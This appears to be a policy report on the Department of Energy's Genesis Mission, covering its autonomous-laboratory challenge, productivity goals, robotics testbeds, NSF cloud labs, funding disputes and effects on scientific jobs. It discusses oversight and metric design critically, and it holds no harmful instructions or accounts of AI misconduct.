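DOE announced its list of challenges on February 12, 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). The order had asked for at least 20, and DOE chose 26. They range from fusion power and the electricity grid to nuclear weapons materials and the search for new physics. Number 13 is "Achieving AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories". Its entry in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* has four parts:

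- **Challenge.** The pace of discovery depends on experiments that people direct, and on whether AI tools exist that can control complex experiments with huge numbers of possible settings. These bottlenecks delay breakthroughs and waste time on expensive national facilities. Automating at least some of the steps would yield more data for AI models and make experiments easier to repeat.
- **AI solution.** DOE will build AI into experiments and data analysis. The tools include robots, AI that runs beside the instruments, real-time analysis and feedback, software that generates hypotheses, and systems for organising and sharing data.
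- **Justification.** Scientists could explore complex phenomena at an unprecedented rate and scale, which DOE considers critical to the mission's goals. The national laboratories and their user facilities already have the equipment and expertise to begin.
- **National impact.** Faster development of new materials and molecules would help energy, computing, national security and biotechnology. The laboratories would also train a workforce fluent in AI, data science and experimentation.

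The entry has no numerical targets, whether for the number of laboratories, speed, cost or date. Other entries do include targets. For nuclear power, DOE wants schedules at least twice as fast and operating costs more than 50 per cent lower. For the grid, it wants decisions 20 to 100 times faster and an improvement of at least 10 per cent in cost and reliability. Without a target, it will be hard to tell whether DOE has met the challenge of autonomous laboratories.

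The entry also doesn't mention human oversight, which DOE did consider elsewhere. DOE's plan for reactors keeps a human in the loop, and its plan for nuclear emergencies includes human approvals that auditors can check. In a challenge on materials for nuclear weapons, AI agents would invent and test ways to purify plutonium and pass only the best options to scientists for review, so the scientists would never see most of the experiments.

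The Department of Energy's website lists two projects at national laboratories under the challenge. PNNL's BacterAI software chooses experiments on microbes and can issue new ones in minutes instead of days, so it fits the challenge's description well. Argonne's COMB FLOW AI uses digital twins of combustion systems to predict how fuels burn, and its description includes no robots or laboratory experiments.

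IFP supports the mission but thinks 26 challenges are too many, pointing out that the Manhattan Project had one goal. It urges DOE to choose a handful with measurable outcomes. DOE may have good reasons to keep a broad list, since dropping a challenge could reduce a national laboratory's funding and lose the mission a few votes in Congress. IFP also questions how much DOE should do in autonomous laboratories now that start-ups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs have raised large sums to build them.

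### Doubling research productivity in a decade

In its December release, DOE promised to double the "productivity and impact" of American investment in science and engineering within a decade. This is the mission's headline goal, but it does not appear in the order. By June 2026, Gil was applying the goal to all of the country's research and development, which he put at a trillion dollars a year, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

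Neither the order nor the December release defines productivity. Zhang reported that Gil named four measures of success at a House hearing that month: computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the problem-solving ability of the AI models, and whether scientists adopt them. Three of the four describe resources or their use, and could improve without leading to more discoveries. The yearly report that the order requires comes closer to measuring productivity, since it must describe measurable scientific advances, publications and prototypes.

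The missing definition matters for jobs because productivity is output divided by input, so a laboratory can double it by producing twice as much with the same staff or the same amount with half the staff. The word "impact" suggests that DOE means the first, as does the description by Brian Babin, the House science committee's chairman, who spoke of pairing scientists with intelligent systems (Babin (2025), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin*), but the goal does not rule out cutting staff.

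Doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7.2 per cent a year. Faster experiments can contribute only so much, because they are only part of a project. If experiments take up a share *p* of a project's time and become *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Take a two-year project in which experiments fill 12 months, an assumed share of one half. Planning, securing money, interpreting results and writing fill the rest. Robots that work 100 times faster, the figure reported for A-Lab, cut the experiments to about four days. The other 12 months remain, so the project is 1.98 times faster. The result depends much more on the share than on the robots:

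| Share of time spent on experiments | Experiments 10 times faster | Experiments 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 4.81 |

At the hearing, Gil spoke of AI models working 100, 1,000 and even 10,000 times as fast as traditional systems. If experiments take half of a project's time and do not get faster, speeding up the other half 10,000 times instead of 100 would raise the overall gain only from 1.98 times to just under 2.

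The formula assumes that the rest of the work takes the same amount of time, which may change. The mission's agents are also supposed to help with analysis and hypotheses, and if AI cut the other 12 months by a tenth, the project would be 2.2 times faster. Robots could also run more experiments per project, which might lead to better results rather than quicker ones. But A-Lab's diffraction patterns needed checking by hand, and such checking lengthens the part of the project that robots do not speed up.

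The larger difficulty is that DOE's Office of Science has a budget of only about $8 billion a year, according to IFP, or 0.8 per cent of Gil's trillion dollars. If research output is proportional to spending, making all the research it funds ten times as productive would raise national research output by about 7 per cent, roughly one year of the growth the goal requires. Nearly all of the doubling would have to come from companies, universities and other agencies that adopt the mission's tools or build their own.

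## Building and paying for the laboratories in 2026

Universities and companies can adopt DOE's autonomous laboratories only if the robots work outside the rooms where engineers first set them up. A-Lab and Polybot each handle one kind of material on one set of machines. On May 14, 2026, DOE invited its national laboratories to propose testbeds, which are shared installations for trying out and measuring robots and software before laboratories rely on them. The department wanted to reduce bottlenecks and make experiments run longer and easier to repeat (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces 2026 Lab Call on Robotics and Automation Testbeds*, 2026).

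Kapoor (2026), in *Robotics & Automation Testbeds for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, told applicants to expect two or three awards totaling about $30 million over three years, if Congress provided the money. Only national laboratories could lead, but every testbed needed a partner from outside DOE's laboratories and some industry involvement. DOE excluded projects that would serve only one scientific application, AI software that would not be tested on a physical robot, and remotely operated robots with no path to autonomy.

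Kapoor also encouraged teams to explore robots that learn laboratory skills from human demonstrations. Technicians would presumably give many of these demonstrations, training machines to do part of their own job.

### Counting how often people step in

DOE wanted each team to measure its results, and one measure Kapoor suggested was "mean time between human interventions". If a robotic chemistry line runs for a full 168-hour week and someone has to step in 28 times to free a jammed rack or refill a bottle, the mean time between interventions is six hours. If the interventions are spread evenly around the clock, about 21 of the 28 happen outside a 40-hour working week, when somebody has to be on call.

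If engineers raise the mean time between interruptions to 24 hours, the line needs a technician only seven times a week. One technician could then look after four such lines with no more interruptions than before. The laboratory could do four times as much work with the same staff, or employ fewer people.

One weakness of this measure is that a robot that carries on after something has gone wrong scores better than one that stops and asks. The researchers behind A-Lab's glovebox system want their AI agents to defer to people when unsure, but a laboratory that did this would score worse. Kapoor listed other measures that could correct for this, including task success rate, the reproducibility of results, and how well a skill transfers to other tasks and sites.

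### The four testbeds

On October 8 the Department of Energy (DOE) chose four projects, one more than its planned maximum. If the total is still $30 million, they will average $2.5 million a year each, less than the $3 million minimum DOE had expected to give. *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026) describes what each project will build. It uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where DOE's July releases used "AI", but the new term does not imply a system beyond human ability.

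MAESTRO, led by Argonne, will develop reusable robot skills that improve with experience. A robot that has learned to pick up a vial at one bench may fail at another where the rack is a different height. The team will develop the skills first in a central practice area, then at several sites where scientists do real experiments.

Brookhaven's project, DART, deals with reliability. The team will build simulations that expose robots to difficult conditions, and compile an "atlas" of verified failures. It will also check whether the experiment succeeded, not just whether the robot completed its movements. In the film example, a robot could place a plate in the heater perfectly without detecting that the film had already cracked. Of the four projects, DART comes closest to addressing A-Lab's problem, where robots made powders successfully but the software misidentified some of them.

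TRACE, at Oak Ridge, tackles incompatible equipment, which DOE's laboratories complained about in 2023. It builds on INTERSECT, Oak Ridge's existing system for linking automated laboratories. The team will write "typed capability contracts", which describe in a fixed format what a device can do. A furnace's contract might give its temperature range, so that planning software could reject an impossible request before any robot moved. The team will also record how each result came about, so that outsiders can rerun its tests. *A Grassroots Network and Community Roadmap for Interconnected Autonomous Science Laboratories* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2025) proposed linking such laboratories five months before the Genesis order.

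SLAC, a national laboratory in California, leads SPIRE, whose main challenge is speed. At facilities that study samples with X-rays or electrons, some decisions take hours and others must be made within microseconds. People can decide which sample to load next, but they cannot react to a detector that quickly. SPIRE will connect the robots that handle samples to the detectors, the accelerator's controls and nearby computers, so that software can make both kinds of decision.

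DOE expects the four teams to share their software, training materials and safety practices. The safety work partly fills a gap in the executive order, which has no rules for software that picks a dangerous experiment.

### Laboratories that researchers can use remotely

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is spending far more on autonomous laboratories than DOE is on its testbed programme. NSF is giving $380 million over four years to 20 teams that will build programmable cloud laboratories, an average of $4.75 million a year per team. The Astera Institute, a science philanthropy, is adding about $20 million, mainly to standardise data and publish results faster. The laboratories cover fields from biotechnology to metals and electronics, and several have DOE laboratories as partners.

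Boston University, in an account quoted by the university association AAU, explained that a study could move between laboratories as it needed different equipment. A biologist at a small college might have a protein made in one state and tested in another, without owning a robot. Such users would be able to run experiments they previously could not, and the robots would not replace any existing jobs in their work.

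Carnegie Mellon University is one of the 20 recipients, and it also leads a DOE-funded project with Argonne and Lawrence Livermore to connect autonomous laboratories. AI agents will write the instructions for each laboratory's robots and test them on a digital twin before using the real machines, according to the university's *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement*. Engineers now write these instructions by hand. DOE's agency for high-risk energy technology, ARPA-E, also supports autonomous laboratories for developing catalysts.

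### What happened to the order's deadlines

DOE had until August 21 to try to demonstrate a first working capability of the Platform. Early in the year, Gil promised a "minimum viable product", FedScoop reported. DOE has since unveiled the Platform, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Research teams that won awards in July get access to the Platform's AI agents, commercial models and supercomputers. DOE's description of that access does not mention robotic laboratories, so the computing side of the Platform appears well ahead of the experimental side.

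The Department of Energy (DOE) review of robotic laboratories was due on July 22, 2026, but its status is unclear. DOE's main page for the mission, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), did not show the review when the department updated it on September 18. The first yearly report was due on November 24. Neither seems to be public, though DOE may have completed both, since the order requires it only to carry out the review and send the report to the President. Without the review, outsiders cannot tell how many robotic laboratories the government thinks it has, or what operating standards it wants for them.

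### The money

In March DOE opened a $293 million competition for teams working on its 26 challenges. Phase I awards would be worth $500,000 to $750,000, and Phase II awards $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). The competition drew the largest response of any DOE funding competition. On July 22 the department selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (Department of Energy, 2026). The largest is a $60 million nuclear energy project, twice the expected budget for all the robotics testbeds.

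On October 8, DOE announced 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six Phase I projects, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department counted 297 projects in the first year, one more than the sum of the July and October selections. Berkeley Lab will lead work on running particle accelerators autonomously, and a team in San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train AI models. One geothermal project shares the name MAESTRO with Argonne's robots but is unrelated to them.

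By the mission's first anniversary, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it, Wilkinson reported, and companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. Some of the federal money is probably for work that agencies would have funded anyway. NSF, for example, counts its network of cloud laboratories as a core contribution, although a federal commission recommended such a network before the mission existed.

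For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November Senate appropriators proposed up to $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three DOE offices. That is 39 per cent of the request, although the two figures cover different parts of the department.

Neither chamber has finished its spending bills. DOE is operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary law that expires on December 11. As of November 30, lawmakers expected to pass another stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). If they don't, funding will lapse for the third time in 2026. The Genesis Mission will probably have to wait until spring for any larger budget even if the stopgap passes.

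### Does Genesis take money from other research?

Physicists who depend on DOE began to worry in March, when the department's Office of Science said it would merge its high-energy and nuclear physics programmes. Every physicist interviewed for *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (Cho, 2026) expected those programmes to lose money to Genesis. Some saw a more practical reason for the merger, including Young-Kee Kim of the University of Chicago, who said the office had lost too many staff to keep its old structure.

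The physicists have some grounds for concern. Most of the mission's awards come from DOE's regular budget or from money that the national laboratories can spend on research they choose, according to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. Unless those budgets grow, other projects must shrink. AIP reported that the administration's 2027 request would cut funding for DOE's modelling of the Earth and environment by 76 per cent and direct the rest towards AI and the mission. The computing programme that funds the robotics testbeds would lose 1 per cent.

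Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. He wants Congress to increase overall spending on research and development and pass a bipartisan law making the mission permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). In November he told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding". A bigger budget would ease the conflict, but the administration has proposed deep cuts to other science. On the day DOE announced its 278 projects, the President's science adviser said that federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

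Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, told Liu that the $293 million competition was "a good thing to do", but worried that the administration running it also wanted to cut NSF's budget by 55 per cent, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. He doesn't think DOE can replace NSF, which pays for basic research in many more fields. NSF replied that its work complements DOE's and that the two agencies coordinate.

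Genesis cannot explain most of the proposed cut to NSF, because the $4.8 billion NSF would lose is four times what the White House requested for DOE's AI and quantum office. Congress seems unlikely to agree to the cut, since House appropriators backed a 20 per cent cut and the Senate's draft has a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). But a large cut would hurt the government's plans for autonomous laboratories, because NSF's cloud laboratories have more than 12 times the expected budget of DOE's testbeds.

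Many scientists want funding for both core research and Genesis. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents researchers in universities, industry and national laboratories, made core research its top priority in a letter on the 2028 budget and asked for an extra $400 million for it. It also requested $600 million more for a group of national missions that includes Genesis, quantum technology and fusion.

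### Will the laboratories assist scientists or replace them?

Officials consistently say scientists will stay involved. Gil has called AI "a tool", AIP reported, and wants the mission to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use it. Erwin Gianchandani, who oversees the cloud laboratories at NSF, promised "researchers and students alongside the automated systems at every step of the way". *A Genesis Mission Roadmap for AI-Accelerated National Breakthroughs*, by Garimella, Kohli and other DOE advisers, says AI "will not eliminate the need for experiments, facilities, or human creativity" and refers to "semi-autonomous laboratories".

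The people building the systems describe a smaller role for humans. Carnegie Mellon University wants robotic laboratories to carry out complex experiments together "with minimal human involvement". Labcompare's *In 5 Years, Federal Lab Wants AI to Influence Every Experiment* reports that Runkle, who directs a new robotics centre at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, wants autonomy to "touch every experiment" within five years. Systems that only help analyse the data could meet that goal, so scientists could still keep most of their work.

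The advisers' targets are harder to reconcile with their reassurance. For research on permanent magnets, Garimella and colleagues would count it as success if AI cut the number of experiments ten-fold and routine experimental cycles were 75 per cent autonomous. They don't define the second figure, but if it means that people direct a quarter of the experiments, a project that once took 1,000 experiments, all directed by people, would take 100, with people directing 25. Laboratories would then need to start 40 times as many projects for people to direct as many experiments as before. Experimentalists could also spend more time on unusual experiments, which the autonomy target doesn't cover.

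Work at A-Lab has already changed in a way that neither side describes well. Sisson reported that its robots run all night and that graduate students answer their alerts, sometimes from bed. The lab still needs the students, but fixing a jammed rack at 3 a.m. teaches them less about chemistry than planning an experiment would. If the testbeds make these alerts rarer, students will be woken less often, and laboratories will need fewer people to respond.

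DOE has given some thought to workforce training. Kapoor listed it among the subjects that a testbed could cover, though teams did not have to choose it. Garimella and colleagues propose measures ranging from school science to graduate fellowships and postdoctoral research, which would mostly help people entering science and offer little to technicians who now prepare samples.
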